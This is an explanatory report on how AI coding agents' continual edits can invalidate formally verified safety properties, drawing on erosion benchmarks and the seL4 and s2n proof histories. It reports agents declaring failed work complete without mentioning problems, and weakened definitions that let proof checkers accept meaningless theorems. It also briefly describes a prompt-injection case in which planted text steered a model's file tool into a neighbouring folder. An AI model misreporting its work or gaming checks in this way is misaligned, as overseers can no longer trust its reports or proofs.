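# Keeping verified safety properties true while AI agents continuously rewrite the code

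## What a proof guarantees, and four ways an edit can undo it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what its designers require. The designers state the requirement in a formal language, a person or a machine builds a proof that the code meets it, and a computer program checks the proof. Engineers have used it on operating system kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries. It stayed rare elsewhere because a proof cost far more than the code it covered, and experts had to update the proof whenever the code changed.

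AI coding agents are changing this. These language models edit files, run tools and act on the results, and they now write proofs as well as programs. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, by the developers of the verification language F\*, reports that agents wrote a verified garbage collector for the OCaml language and a verified implementation of TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures web connections. Each is more than 100,000 lines long, including proofs.

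Agents also rewrite programs, many times a day in a busy project, and a proof covers exactly one version of a program. Every edit therefore reopens the question of whether the guarantee still holds. The guarantees at issue are safety properties. A safety property is a statement that something bad never happens in any run of a program, such as a write outside a permitted folder. (Its counterpart, a liveness property, is a statement that something good eventually happens, such as every saved file reaching the disk, and it needs a different style of proof.)

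### The parts of a verified program

Suppose a small program saves users' files in the folder `/data`. When a user supplies a name such as `ann/notes.txt`, a function called `resolve(root, name)` turns it into a full path, `/data/ann/notes.txt`, and the program writes to that path. But `..` in a path means the parent folder (University of Wisconsin-Madison, *Directory Traversal*), so a user who supplies `../etc/passwd` may get the program to write outside `/data` and overwrite a system file. Security engineers call this weakness path traversal, and MITRE's standard catalogue lists it as *CWE-22*.

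This version of `resolve` avoids the danger by skipping every `..` it meets. The notation is a simplified form of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```
method resolve(root, name) returns (path)
  requires root is an absolute path without ".."
  ensures  Inside(root, path)
{
  path := root;
  for each part of name, split at "/"
    invariant Inside(root, path)
  {
    if part is not "", "." or ".."
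      { path := path + "/" + part; }
  }
}
```

The instructions that set `path` are the code. The specification is the formal statement of what the code must do, and it starts with the `requires` and `ensures` lines. Together those two lines form a contract: what a function requires of its caller and guarantees in return. Whoever calls `resolve` must supply a sensible root, and gets back a path inside that root. As a theorem, with the condition on the root understood, this reads:

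for every name, Inside(root, resolve(root, name)).

The specification also includes every definition that the statement uses, such as `Inside`. `Inside(root, path)` holds when the components of the root are the first components of the path, after both are split at the slashes and any `..` is resolved. For example, `/data/ann/notes.txt` is inside `/data`, but `/database/x` is not, because its first component is `database` rather than `data`.

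The proof is the argument that the code meets the specification. For a loop, it relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. By induction, the invariant holds after any number of steps, so the proof covers names with any number of parts. In `resolve`, the invariant is that the path built so far lies inside the root. The path starts as the root itself, which counts as inside. Each step either leaves the path unchanged or adds one ordinary component to the end, so the components at the beginning stay the same. The path is therefore still inside the root when the loop stops, as the `ensures` line requires.

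A proof checker is a program that accepts or rejects a proof, so people don't have to read the proof, which can be enormous. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how agents verified xv6, a small teaching operating system, in 1.6 million lines for the prover Rocq. Most of those lines are proofs, and apart from how long they take to check, their content hardly matters as long as Rocq accepts them and they prove the desired top-level theorem. Even the contracts of individual kernel functions need little trust, because if an agent gets one wrong in a way that puts two parts of the kernel in conflict, Rocq rejects the proof of the top-level theorem. People still have to read that theorem and the definitions it depends on.

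All of this rests on trusted assumptions, the facts that the proof takes for granted. *What the Proofs Assume* lists them for seL4, a verified kernel in practical use. They include about 340 lines of ARM assembly code, about 1,200 lines of boot code, the hardware, and the good behaviour of any device that accesses memory directly. The developers also assume that their prover checked the proof correctly, though they consider that a much smaller worry than the rest. The file-saving program has an assumption that is easy to miss, which is that `/data/ann` is not a symbolic link. If it were, the operating system would follow the link to some other folder, and `Inside` would not detect this because it checks only the text of the path.

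### How a proof differs from a test

A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with what the tester expected. Someone could try `resolve` on a few hundred awkward names and still not know for certain how it would handle the next one. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed in 1972 that testing can reveal bugs but never show that none remain. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that there are exceptions, since trying every input amounts to a proof when a function has a finite set of them. There are far too many possible file names to try them all, but the theorem about `resolve` covers every one because its proof doesn't depend on which name the user typed.

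A recent experiment applied both methods to the same code. Ten agents had written and verified lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, in the prover Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. A programmer then had another agent attack the code with fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of malformed inputs. According to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, about 105 million runs found no memory flaw in the verified code, but they did find two bugs outside the proofs. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which every Lean program depends. The other was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything. The absence of memory flaws in the verified code is partly due to Lean's type system, which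 rules out many memory errors before anyone states a theorem.

### How a checker reaches its verdict

In an interactive prover such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, a person or agent writes proof steps that a small kernel checks. The author states a theorem, the prover displays what remains to be shown, and the author gives a command, such as splitting into cases, using induction on the parts of the name, or unfolding the definition of `Inside`. In Lean, these commands are called tactics. A tactic may run elaborate search code, but the kernel checks the piece of proof it outputs, which is written in a simple core logic. A bug in a tactic therefore does not threaten soundness, as Lean's reference manual explains, but a bug in the kernel does. In July 2026 the developers fixed a kernel bug that, according to Lean's release notes (2026), let a malicious program obtain a proof of any statement. Ramana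 Kumar had used it, with AI assistance, to produce a spurious disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known conjecture about whole numbers. By the developers' own account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they fixed the bug one hour after it was reported.

An automated verifier such as Dafny or Verus turns code that the programmer has annotated with contracts and invariants into logical queries, and a solver searches for counterexamples. For the loop in `resolve`, the query is roughly whether there is a path inside the root and a part of a name for which one turn of the loop leaves the path outside. The answer "unsatisfiable" means that no such case exists. Verus, which verifies Rust programs, accepts a function only if the solver z3 returns that answer for every query, as *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes. Verus's users therefore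 trust both z3, a large solver, and the translation that produces its queries. Philipp had agents build small verified checkers to re-examine z3's answers, and these certified all 3,726 queries from 20 packages of the project's own code. The same project found soundness defects in five solvers, including z3.

Automated verifiers usually check one piece of code at a time to stay fast. According to the introductory guide to Dafny, when one method calls another, Dafny relies on the called method's contract and ignores its body. Dafny proves separately that the body meets the contract.

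### Four edits to the file-saving program

Suppose that agents now maintain the program. Each of the following edits starts from the version of `resolve` printed above.

Edit A makes `resolve` honour `..` in names, because a user who supplies `ann/../bob.txt` expects `/data/bob.txt` and the current code returns `/data/ann/bob.txt`. The agent changes the loop so that `..` removes the last component of the path built so far. This breaks the invariant when the path is still `/data`, because removing the last component leaves `/`, which is outside `/data`. The name `../etc/passwd` then leads to `/etc/passwd`. The property is now false, so a sound checker cannot accept any proof of it, and the agent's change is rejected. The feature can be implemented safely. The Go Blog describes a file interface, new in Go 1.24, that permits `a/../b` but refuses any path that would leave the root. An agent that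 added the same restriction could get its version of `resolve` through the checker.

Edit B moves code without changing what `resolve` returns for any name. The agent puts the test for `..` into a helper method, `clean`, which returns the list of parts to keep, and `resolve` joins them. Dafny rejects the edit because `clean` has no contract, so Dafny cannot rule out that the list contains `..`. Adding a one-line contract fixes this by guaranteeing that no part in the list is `..` or contains a slash. Dafny then checks `clean` against that contract, and `resolve` passes again.

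The helper in edit B is tiny, but the same problem is familiar in industry. Galois' *Proofs Should Repair Themselves* says that automated tools can often re-establish a proof after a small change, but typically fail once programmers have restructured the code beyond a certain point, even if the software has no defects. Edits A and B produce the same error, that the verifier could not establish the invariant. The guide to Dafny says such an error can mean either that the code contradicts its specification or that the verifier is not clever enough, and that telling the two apart can be difficult. An agent that confuses them will either try to silence a correct warning about A or throw away good work in B.

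Edit C leaves `resolve` alone and rewrites `Inside` so that a path is inside the root if its text begins with the root's text. This looks like a simplification, since one line replaces the splitting at slashes. The theorem's wording is unchanged, and the checker accepts it because every path that `resolve` returns begins with `/data`. But `/database/x` now also counts as inside `/data`, and so does `/data/../etc/passwd`, because the new definition ignores the `..`.

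The program is still as safe as it was, because `resolve` hasn't changed. But an agent's next edit could delete the test for `..`, so that `resolve` simply joins the root and the name, and the checker would accept that too.

Programmers make the mistake in edit C often enough that GitHub's code scanner has a rule for it. The usual cause, according to GitHub's *Partial path traversal vulnerability*, is a missing slash at the end of the folder's name. GitHub's *GHSA-62Q4-447F-WV8H* (2026) records a case in a Python package that builds documentation. In May 2023 a commit meant to fix a different problem replaced a strict folder comparison with a text-prefix test, and for the next three years every release treated `docs_secret` as part of `docs`. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-34451 Detail*, the file memory tool in Anthropic's TypeScript toolkit used the same kind of test on paths supplied by the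 model. An attacker who planted instructions in text that the model read could get it to read and write files in a neighbouring folder. Both cases involved run-time checks in unverified code. When the same mistake is in a definition that a proof relies on, the proof checker still accepts the proof.

According to Lean's manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the intended one. For untrusted proofs, including unreviewed AI-generated ones, the manual recommends a tool called comparator, which checks the theorem and every definition it uses, directly or indirectly, against a trusted copy. This check would expose edit C. Reading the changes by eye is less dependable. Spiwack (2026), in *Are we formal proofs yet?*, had an agent write and verify a small logic solver, and found that altered statements are very hard to spot among many updated proofs.

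Edit D adds a function called `export`, which packs a user's files into one archive and writes it wherever the user asks. It calls the operating system directly, without calling `resolve`. The edit changes neither `resolve` nor `Inside`, so the old proof still checks. But a user can now ask for the archive at `/etc/passwd`, and the program will write it there. The theorem covers only the return value of `resolve`. It protected the program only because every write went through `resolve`, a fact nobody had stated or proved.

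The archive reader in lean-zip had much the same problem as `export`. The proofs covered compression and decompression, but the unverified reader used the size given in the file's header without checking it, so a 156-byte file could crash the program by making it request exabytes of memory. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a case from security software that agents wrote and verified in the language SPARK, where one proof was correct but nobody had specified the property that mattered. The developers of seL4 warn of the same gap in their own kernel, where users may expect behaviour that none of the proved properties captures. In the file-saving program, a better specification would narrow the gap. If the operation that writes to disk itself required `Inside(root, path)` of every caller, the verifier would reject `export`, provided that no code could write to disk another way.

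### What it means for the guarantee to survive

The guarantee survives an edit when the property is true, it has a checked proof, and the proved statement still matches what people meant about the program that runs. The four edits break these three conditions in different combinations.

| Edit | Property true of the whole program | Proof accepted | Statement still fits the intent |
|---|---|---|---|
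| A: `resolve` honours `..` | no | no | yes |
| B: code moves to a helper | yes | no | yes |
| C: `Inside` becomes a text-prefix test | yes, until a later edit exploits it | yes | no |
| D: `export` bypasses `resolve` | no | yes | no |

If the checker accepts the proof, the proved statement matches the intended property, and the trusted assumptions hold, then the property is true. The converse is not guaranteed, since a true property may lack a proof. An accepted proof of the wrong statement does not show that the intended property is true.

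Many projects protect their code with a merge gate, an automatic check that a change must pass before it enters the shared codebase. A gate that only runs the proof checker would block edits A and B, a harmless cleanup and a real defect. It would admit edit C, which made the theorem meaningless, and edit D, which opened the whole disk to any user.

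## How code changes when agents keep modifying it

Each of the four edits to the file-saving program started from the same tidy version of `resolve`. In a busy project, each edit starts from the code the previous edits left, and a long series of sensible changes can produce a program that nobody would have designed. In the 1970s Meir Lehman, who studied how large programs evolve, proposed a law of increasing complexity: a program becomes more complex as people keep changing it, unless they do extra work to keep it simple.

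The same thing happens to harnesses, the programs that give a language model its tools and control what it reads. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) followed 35 releases of Qwen Code CLI, a harness for coding agents. With the same model throughout, the harness grew steadily more complex and the model processed nearly twice as much text, but the agent's success rate fluctuated without improving overall.

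Under Lehman's law of increasing complexity, a program becomes more complex as people modify it, unless someone works to maintain or reduce its complexity. Agents might do that work with little effort, or they might skip it and add complexity faster than people did.

### Measuring complexity

The usual measure of a single function's complexity is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976. It counts the independent paths through the function, where each path includes at least one branch that the others lack. In practice it is one more than the number of decision points, such as `if` tests and loops. `resolve` has one loop and one `if`, so its complexity is 3. In the first path, the loop ends without handling any part of the name. In the second, it skips a part, and in the third, it adds a part to the path it is building.

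Adding up this number over a whole program is not very informative, because any program that grows gains branches. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, therefore measure how concentrated the complexity is. They give each function f a mass,

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f),

where CC is the cyclomatic complexity and SLOC is the number of lines of source code. The square root keeps sheer length from dominating. Structural erosion is then the share of the mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10:

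erosion = (mass of all functions with CC > 10) ÷ (mass of all functions).

Suppose the file-saving program consists of three functions.

| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `resolve` | 3 | 12 | 3 × √12 ≈ 10.4 |
| `save` | 4 | 16 | 4 × √16 = 16 |
| `main` | 9 | 25 | 9 × √25 = 45 |

No function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 0. An agent then adds two options directly to `main`, raising its complexity to 11 and its length to 36 lines. Its mass becomes 11 × √36 = 66, and erosion becomes 66 ÷ (10.4 + 16 + 66), or about 0.71. If the agent had put the new options in a separate function, `main` could have stayed below the threshold and erosion would still be 0. The jump is so large because the program is tiny. In a program with hundreds of functions, one crossing the threshold barely changes the score.

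### Agents extending their own programs

SlopCodeBench has 36 programming problems that grow in stages called checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in total. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. At first the tool only has to find text patterns in Python files, but later checkpoints add other languages, patterns that match the structure of code, and automatic fixes. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through its first version will have to rework it. At each checkpoint the agent receives its earlier code but has no memory of writing it. It sees a description of the program's required external behavior but not the tests, so it has to choose the internal design itself.

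Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.5 and Kimi K2.6. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy, rose during 75.5%. Programs averaged 3.6 functions with a complexity of at least 10 at the start and 23.7 at the end. In one of Claude Opus 4.7's programs, `main` grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints and its complexity rose sevenfold, because the agent gave each of seven command-line options its own pair of nearly identical branches instead of writing one helper. No agent passed every checkpoint of any problem. GPT 5.5 did best, passing 14.8% of checkpoints. To pass a checkpoint, a program must still pass all the tests from earlier checkpoints.

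To see whether human code does the same, Orlanski and colleagues sampled up to 30 commits from each of 473 open-source Python repositories. Average erosion was 0.34 in the human code and 0.68 in the agents' code. Erosion rose in 53% of the repositories, and by a median of 0.0053 per sampled commit, compared with 0.0264 per checkpoint for agents. The difference in average erosion is convincing, but the difference in how fast it rose is harder to interpret. A checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small, young program, while some repositories have up to two million lines, so a single commit can barely change their overall erosion.

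Asking agents for better code helps somewhat. Orlanski and colleagues gave three GPT models a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, and average erosion fell from 0.64 to 0.42 for GPT 5.3 Codex, from 0.51 to 0.28 for GPT 5.4 and from 0.49 to 0.21 for GPT 5.5. But the programs mostly started cleaner and then deteriorated at about the same rate as without the prompt. Only GPT 5.4's code improved from start to end. With the prompt, GPT 5.5 also passed 9.2% of checkpoints, down from 14.8%.

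Newer models still pass few checkpoints, and their erosion scores are well above the human average. On the leaderboard for the benchmark, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, GPT-6 Astra had the top score in November 2026, passing 16.3% of checkpoints with an erosion score of 0.56. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 13.3% with an erosion score of 0.47, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 14.8% with 0.70. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 14.3% with 0.70 at medium effort, and 12.8% with 0.50 at a higher setting.

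Measuring the code while the agent is still writing it does reduce erosion. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) changed the harness so that after every edit it listed the functions the agent had just touched whose complexity exceeded 6, and prompted the agent to simplify them. They tested GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. A control group received equally frequent reminders without measurements. On SlopCodeBench, final erosion in the control group ranged from 0.05 for Haiku to 0.70 for Luna. With the measurements, it stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. For Haiku, the reminders alone cut erosion by 0.38, and the measurements added little.

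Part of that success comes from how the score works, because an agent can bring a function under the limit by splitting it up, as in the example with `main`, without reducing the program's total number of branches. To check for this, Chapados and colleagues merged every helper with only one caller back into that caller. For three of the four models, only 8% to 18% of the improvement on SlopCodeBench remained. The same three models did write 14% to 21% fewer branches in total, so some of the simplification was real. Lehman's exception seems to apply to agents too, since their code stays much tidier when something in the loop makes them tidy it.

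### Agents in real projects

In real projects, developers might clean up after an agent, but benchmarks don't include developers. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to open-source projects whose developers adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. It identifies 806 such projects by searching GitHub for Cursor's configuration files, and uses the date each project first committed one as its adoption date.

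A plain comparison of before and after would be misleading, because active projects grow anyway. He and colleagues therefore picked 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted Cursor and used a method called difference-in-differences. In its simplest form it is one subtraction:

effect = (change in projects that adopted) − (change in similar projects that did not).

He et al. estimate that adopting Cursor increased code complexity by 41.6% (0.348 on a log scale, and e^0.348 − 1 = 0.416) and warnings from an automatic code checker by 30.3%. Both increases lasted. Developers also added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but that gain was gone after two months. These estimates measure Cursor's effect only if the projects that adopted it and the comparison projects would have developed in parallel without it. This can't be tested directly, but the two groups did move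 together in the months before adoption.

The 41.6% refers to cognitive complexity added up over the whole codebase, so it is not comparable with the erosion scores. Cognitive complexity is higher when code has nested branches and interruptions in its flow. This total rises as a codebase grows, even if the new code is as simple as the old. In a second model that accounted more closely for each project's size and pace of work, Cursor's own effect on complexity was about 9%.

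The study is also dated, because most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, when models were much weaker and a person usually supervised each change. Developers in the comparison group may have used other AI tools, which would make Cursor's effect look smaller. However, complexity increased more in projects where the people who configured Cursor also made at least 80% of the commits, as one would expect if Cursor caused the increase.

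### What the next edit inherits

More complex code is a problem only if it makes something else go wrong. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it makes the agent's next task harder. The paper's benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three real changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempts each change as a task. It attempts the second and third tasks twice, once on code with the developers' earlier changes and once on code with the agent's earlier changes instead. The task and the hidden tests are the same in both attempts, so a consistent difference in success must come from the inherited code.

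Pan and colleagues tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with GPT-5.6 Luna and with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Across 1,996 pairs of attempts, agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own code. The gap was 4.0 points for the second task and 7.2 for the third. It was wider under the stricter standard used in the table, which also requires an attempt to pass all the tests for earlier tasks.

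| Pairs of attempts | Number | Success from the developers' code | Success from the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Agent's own code already failed earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Agent's own code passed all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The whole loss comes from cases where the agent's earlier work was already broken. In two-thirds of the pairs, the agent started from code that failed earlier tests, and it almost never repaired the failure. One project reads patches, which are files that describe changes to text. An agent had to add a method that builds a set of patches from a string, but it dropped the line endings when it split the string into lines. Its code failed that task's tests, which the agent could not see. Its next task was to make another part of the same code accept strings. The agent read its earlier solution, reused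 it, and failed again. When it started from the developers' code instead, it solved this second task.

Where the inherited code passed all earlier tests, agents did as well on their own code as on the developers'. After Pan and colleagues removed tasks that were already solved or could not be checked, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 better. This is good evidence against a large disadvantage, but a small one is still possible, because the interval for the new task alone runs from 3.8 points worse to 1.6 better. The success rates from the developers' code show that these tasks were also easier than the rest.

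*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tests agents on 69 much longer tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps, with two to four hours for each step. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then updates it one version at a time to 5.5. Every step starts from the code the agent left after the previous one, and a task counts as solved only if the agent passes every step.

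| Model | Tasks solved | Steps passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 56.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 40.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1% | 37.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6.5% | 35.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| MiMo 2.6 Pro | 2.9% | 22.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.4% | 13.9% |

Failures clustered in Zeng and colleagues' results: agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step, but only 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Broken code may make later steps harder, but failures would also cluster if some tasks were simply harder throughout. Pan and colleagues ran later steps from correct code. Zeng and colleagues did not, so their results cannot separate the two explanations.

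Only 12% of failed steps lasted until close to the time limit. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. Agents often stopped once their own tests passed, but those tests contained the same misunderstandings as the code. A merge gate that relied on an agent's own report or its own tests would let a lot of broken code through.

### Whether poor structure causes later failures

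The structure of agents' code steadily erodes on SlopCodeBench, but on SWE-Maintain, agents' code does no measurable harm as long as it passes the earlier tests. Both results can be right, because SWE-Maintain records whether the next task succeeded, and the structure of code can worsen for quite a while before it causes a failure.

The programs also differ in who wrote them. On SlopCodeBench the agent writes the entire program, so it causes all of the mess. In SWE-Maintain developers wrote most of the code, and the agent made at most two changes before the final task. The median project had 1,744 lines and the developers' typical change touched 17 of them, so the agent changed too little to erode a program much.

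The main disagreement is about whether erosion causes failures. Orlanski and colleagues suggest that eroded code is harder to extend, and success on their benchmark falls as the problems progress, with agents passing the core tests at 64.6% of checkpoints at the start and 35.5% at the end. But later checkpoints may be harder anyway. Chapados and colleagues tested the question more directly by removing nearly all the erosion on the same benchmark. If erosion had been causing many of the failures, success should have risen, but it didn't for any of the four models. In one of their analyses, success appeared to fall slightly when agents received feedback on both complexity and test coverage. They still expect simpler code to help in larger programs, and argue that the benchmark's programs are too small, and its scores too close to the ceiling, for a benefit to show.

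Some evidence points the other way. He and colleagues found that when a project's complexity rose, its developers added fewer lines afterwards. SWE-Maintain also contains a case where tests missed a weakness in an agent's earlier code. The agent had to make a scheduling library run on Python 3, which no longer has some names that the library used. The developers defined the missing names once for the whole file, but the agent rewrote only the places its task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Then the project gained new code that used the old names, and 8 of the 10 tests for the third task failed with the agent's version.

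Over a handful of edits to a small program, agents mainly pass on broken behaviour, and the effect of poor structure is too small to detect. Nobody can yet extrapolate this to hundreds of edits, because the longest chain in any of these benchmarks has 15 steps. A busy team of agents might complete that many in a morning.

Verified programs are partly protected from this. The agents in SWE-Maintain broke earlier requirements that they couldn't check because the tests were hidden. If a merge gate re-checks a proof after every edit, an agent that breaks a proved property finds out immediately, as with edit A, and the failure doesn't carry over into later edits. The gate protects only what someone has specified and proved, so it would not have stopped edit D.

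### Why complexity matters more for proofs

A proof has to cover every path through a program, while a test follows only one and doesn't get harder to pass when there are many others. Complexity that doesn't affect a benchmark's test results may therefore still make proofs harder.

The safe version of edit A shows how. It honours `..` but refuses any name that would climb above the root:

```
for each part of name, split at "/"
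  invariant Inside(root, path)
{
  if part is "" or "."  { continue; }
  else if part is ".."
  {
    if path == root { return error; }
    path := path without its last component;
  }
  else { path := path + "/" + part; }
}
```

The cyclomatic complexity has gone from 3 to 5. The code is safe, but the old invariant is no longer enough to prove it. When a verifier checks one iteration of the loop, it assumes nothing about `path` except the invariant, so it has to consider every path inside `/data`, including ones the loop never builds. One of these is `/data/a/../../data`. It resolves to `/data`, so it counts as inside, but its text differs from the root's, so the loop doesn't return an error. Removing its last component leaves `/data/a/../..`, which resolves to `/`, so the verifier reports that the invariant may fail.

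Adding a second invariant, that `path` never contains `..`, rules out the troublesome case, but the verifier now has to check that each turn of the loop preserves both invariants. The original loop had two branches and one invariant, so there were two facts to prove. The new loop has two invariants and three branches that continue to the next part of the name, so there are six. One small feature has tripled the number of facts to prove for this loop. A solver can easily check six facts, but a function such as the 240-line `main` on SlopCodeBench would produce far more, and someone would have to find the invariants.

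The number of complete routes through a function grows even faster. Ten yes-or-no conditions in a row give a cyclomatic complexity of 11, just over the threshold for erosion, but they allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes. A solver can often rule out violations on many routes at once, but it must cover every route. If an agent splits the function into two with five conditions each, there are 32 routes through each half, or 64 in total. However, a verifier such as Dafny then needs a contract for each half, as it did for the helper `clean` in edit B. Splitting functions, which accounted for most of the improvement that Chapados and colleagues measured, might therefore help proofs more than it helped tests, provided the agents also wrote good contracts.

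There is data on how proofs grow, although it comes from proofs that people wrote. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, examined 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate theorems from which a large proof is built. They took them from the verification of the seL4 kernel and from the two largest software verifications in a public archive of proofs for the prover Isabelle. The lemmas and their proofs came to about 215,000 lines. The size of a proof rose consistently with the square of the size of the formal statement:

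proof size ≈ c × (statement size)²,

where c is a constant. A statement twice as long tends to need a proof four times as long. Their earlier work had found that effort rises in proportion to the length of the proof, so it would take about four times the effort as well.

This quadratic relation is about statements, and a program can grow while its main theorem stays the same. The theorem about `resolve` is worded the same before and after the safe version of edit A, but the invariant grew. The invariant is an intermediate statement inside the proof, as are most of the lemmas in a large verification. For the same reason, it is risky to estimate proof effort from the amount of code. microkerneldude's *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) uses the relation to argue that comparing projects by their lines of proof per line of code is meaningless, since the ratio would only make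 sense if proof and code grew in proportion.

The quadratic relation also suggests that keeping statements small reduces the total proof size. Splitting one statement of size 10 into two of size 5 cuts the estimate from 100c to 50c, provided the two together can replace the original. Finding such a split is often hard.

None of these studies measured how complexity or proof length changes in a verified program while agents keep editing it. The studies of agents used ordinary code without proofs, and Matichuk and colleagues compared finished lemmas without following a codebase as it changed. The full chain, in which agents make code more complex, complex code needs larger statements, and larger statements need much longer proofs, is therefore an inference.

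The inference could be wrong in either direction. An agent that has to prove something about every branch it adds has a reason to add fewer, so verified code might erode more slowly than the code on SlopCodeBench. Or agents might produce proofs so easily, as with the 1.6 million lines of Rocq for xv6, that proof length hardly matters until checking takes too long to keep up with the edits. Recording the erosion score, lines of proof and checking time at every commit of one agent-maintained verified project would begin to show whether either happens.

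## How proofs were kept current before agents

Long before agents could write proofs, a few teams kept large proofs up to date while programmers were changing the code. The best-documented cases are the seL4 kernel and s2n, Amazon's library for encrypted connections. Facebook's bug finder Infer establishes much less about a program, but it has run on far more code and changes. In each case, people had to deal with whatever a change broke, and the automated checks had to finish before programmers lost patience.

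### seL4

In 2009 seL4 had 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof covered 7,500 of them. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the proof was 200,000 lines long in the prover Isabelle, and about 500,000 by 2015. *Proof Robustness in the seL4 verification* (Klein and Kolanski, 2021) puts it at a million. The C code hardly grew, and *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, still puts it at about 10,000 lines. Much of the added proof covers things the original did not, including security properties such as confidentiality, the compiled binary, and versions of the kernel for more types of processor.

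Most changes to the kernel add features, simplify its interface or make it faster, as Gerwin Klein (2015), one of the leaders of the verification, explained on the project's mailing list. Bug fixes, a constant source of change in ordinary software, are rare in the verified code. Other changes affect only the proof, for example when the team adds a new property. Klein and Kolanski also mention prover updates, which can break a proof even when the kernel hasn't changed.

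The team never measured the cost of maintenance systematically, but it recorded several examples.

| Change to seL4 | Size of the change to the kernel | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | about 1 day's work | 2–3 days |
| System call that combines existing calls | 1 day's work | under 1 person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
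| Reply capabilities | under 5% of the code | about 1 person-year |

The last row shows that a small code change can require a lot of proof work. In seL4, a capability is a token that gives a program the right to use something, such as a region of memory. A reply capability lets a program answer one message, and the kernel then deletes the capability. The proof had relied on the kernel creating and deleting capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, but reply capabilities required the kernel to do both while delivering a message. Updating the proof for this change took 17% of the effort spent on the whole proof until then.

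The expense comes from the invariants, of which seL4 had more than 150. Every operation of the kernel must preserve every invariant, so m invariants and n operations give

m × n facts to prove.

Adding an operation creates m facts to prove, one for each invariant, and most are easy if the operation doesn't change the relevant data. Changing an invariant means proving n facts again, one for each operation, including operations that nobody has edited. Any argument that relied on the old invariant may also fail. In the first and larger part of the original proof, 80% of the work went into invariants.

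Optimisations require little proof work because the seL4 team built the proof in layers. An abstract specification describes what each system call does, a more detailed one describes the design, and the C code comes below both. The team proves that each layer agrees with the one above, and proves the security theorems about the abstract specification alone. If a programmer makes the C code faster without changing what it does, the team has to revisit only the lowest part of the proof. But a new feature usually changes the abstract specification, and then the layering saves little work. When the developers added a new type of capability in July 2025, they had to update several parts of the proof, including those on access control and information flow.

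Klein called predicting the effort of re-proof "a bit of a black art". Many cases are easy, he wrote, but a change to something central might invalidate a lot of the proof. Effort rises in proportion to the length of a proof, but this doesn't help much with planning because nobody knows how many lines a repair will need until it is finished. Klein, Andronick and colleagues studied the effort needed to develop a proof and left the effort of maintaining one for later.

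seL4 is good evidence that a proof can survive many years of change, but its developers chose the changes with the proof in mind. Klein wrote that they tried to pick ones that were compatible with the way seL4 works. They tried out new features without verifying them, and some then sat on an experimental branch for a long time. Anyone else who wanted a verified feature that wasn't already planned had to pay for it. A team of agents that edits a program all day would need either the same restraint or a much cheaper way to update proofs.

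### s2n

A scattered team was continually changing s2n, Amazon's implementation of the TLS protocol, when the verification company Galois began to verify parts of it. The programmers did not plan their changes around the proofs. In November 2016 the proofs became part of continuous integration, the automatic system that builds and tests every proposed change. The system ran them 956 times in roughly the first year, and engineers had to update them by hand only three times. Each time, they finished the update before the programmers had finished reviewing the code change. These figures overstate how well the proofs withstood change, however, because many of the runs checked changes to other parts of s2n.

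One verified component is HMAC, an algorithm that lets the receiver of a message check that nobody has altered it. Its proof has four layers:

1. a theorem that nobody without the key can tell HMAC's output from random data;
2. a short specification that follows the published standard;
3. a longer specification that handles a message in pieces, as the code does;
4. the C code.

The standard has barely changed since 2002, so the engineers rarely have to revisit the upper layers. Continuous integration re-proves only the link between the C code and the longer specification. According to Galois' *Proving Amazon's s2n correct*, the proof lets engineers reason about 3 lines of specification instead of 103 lines of C.

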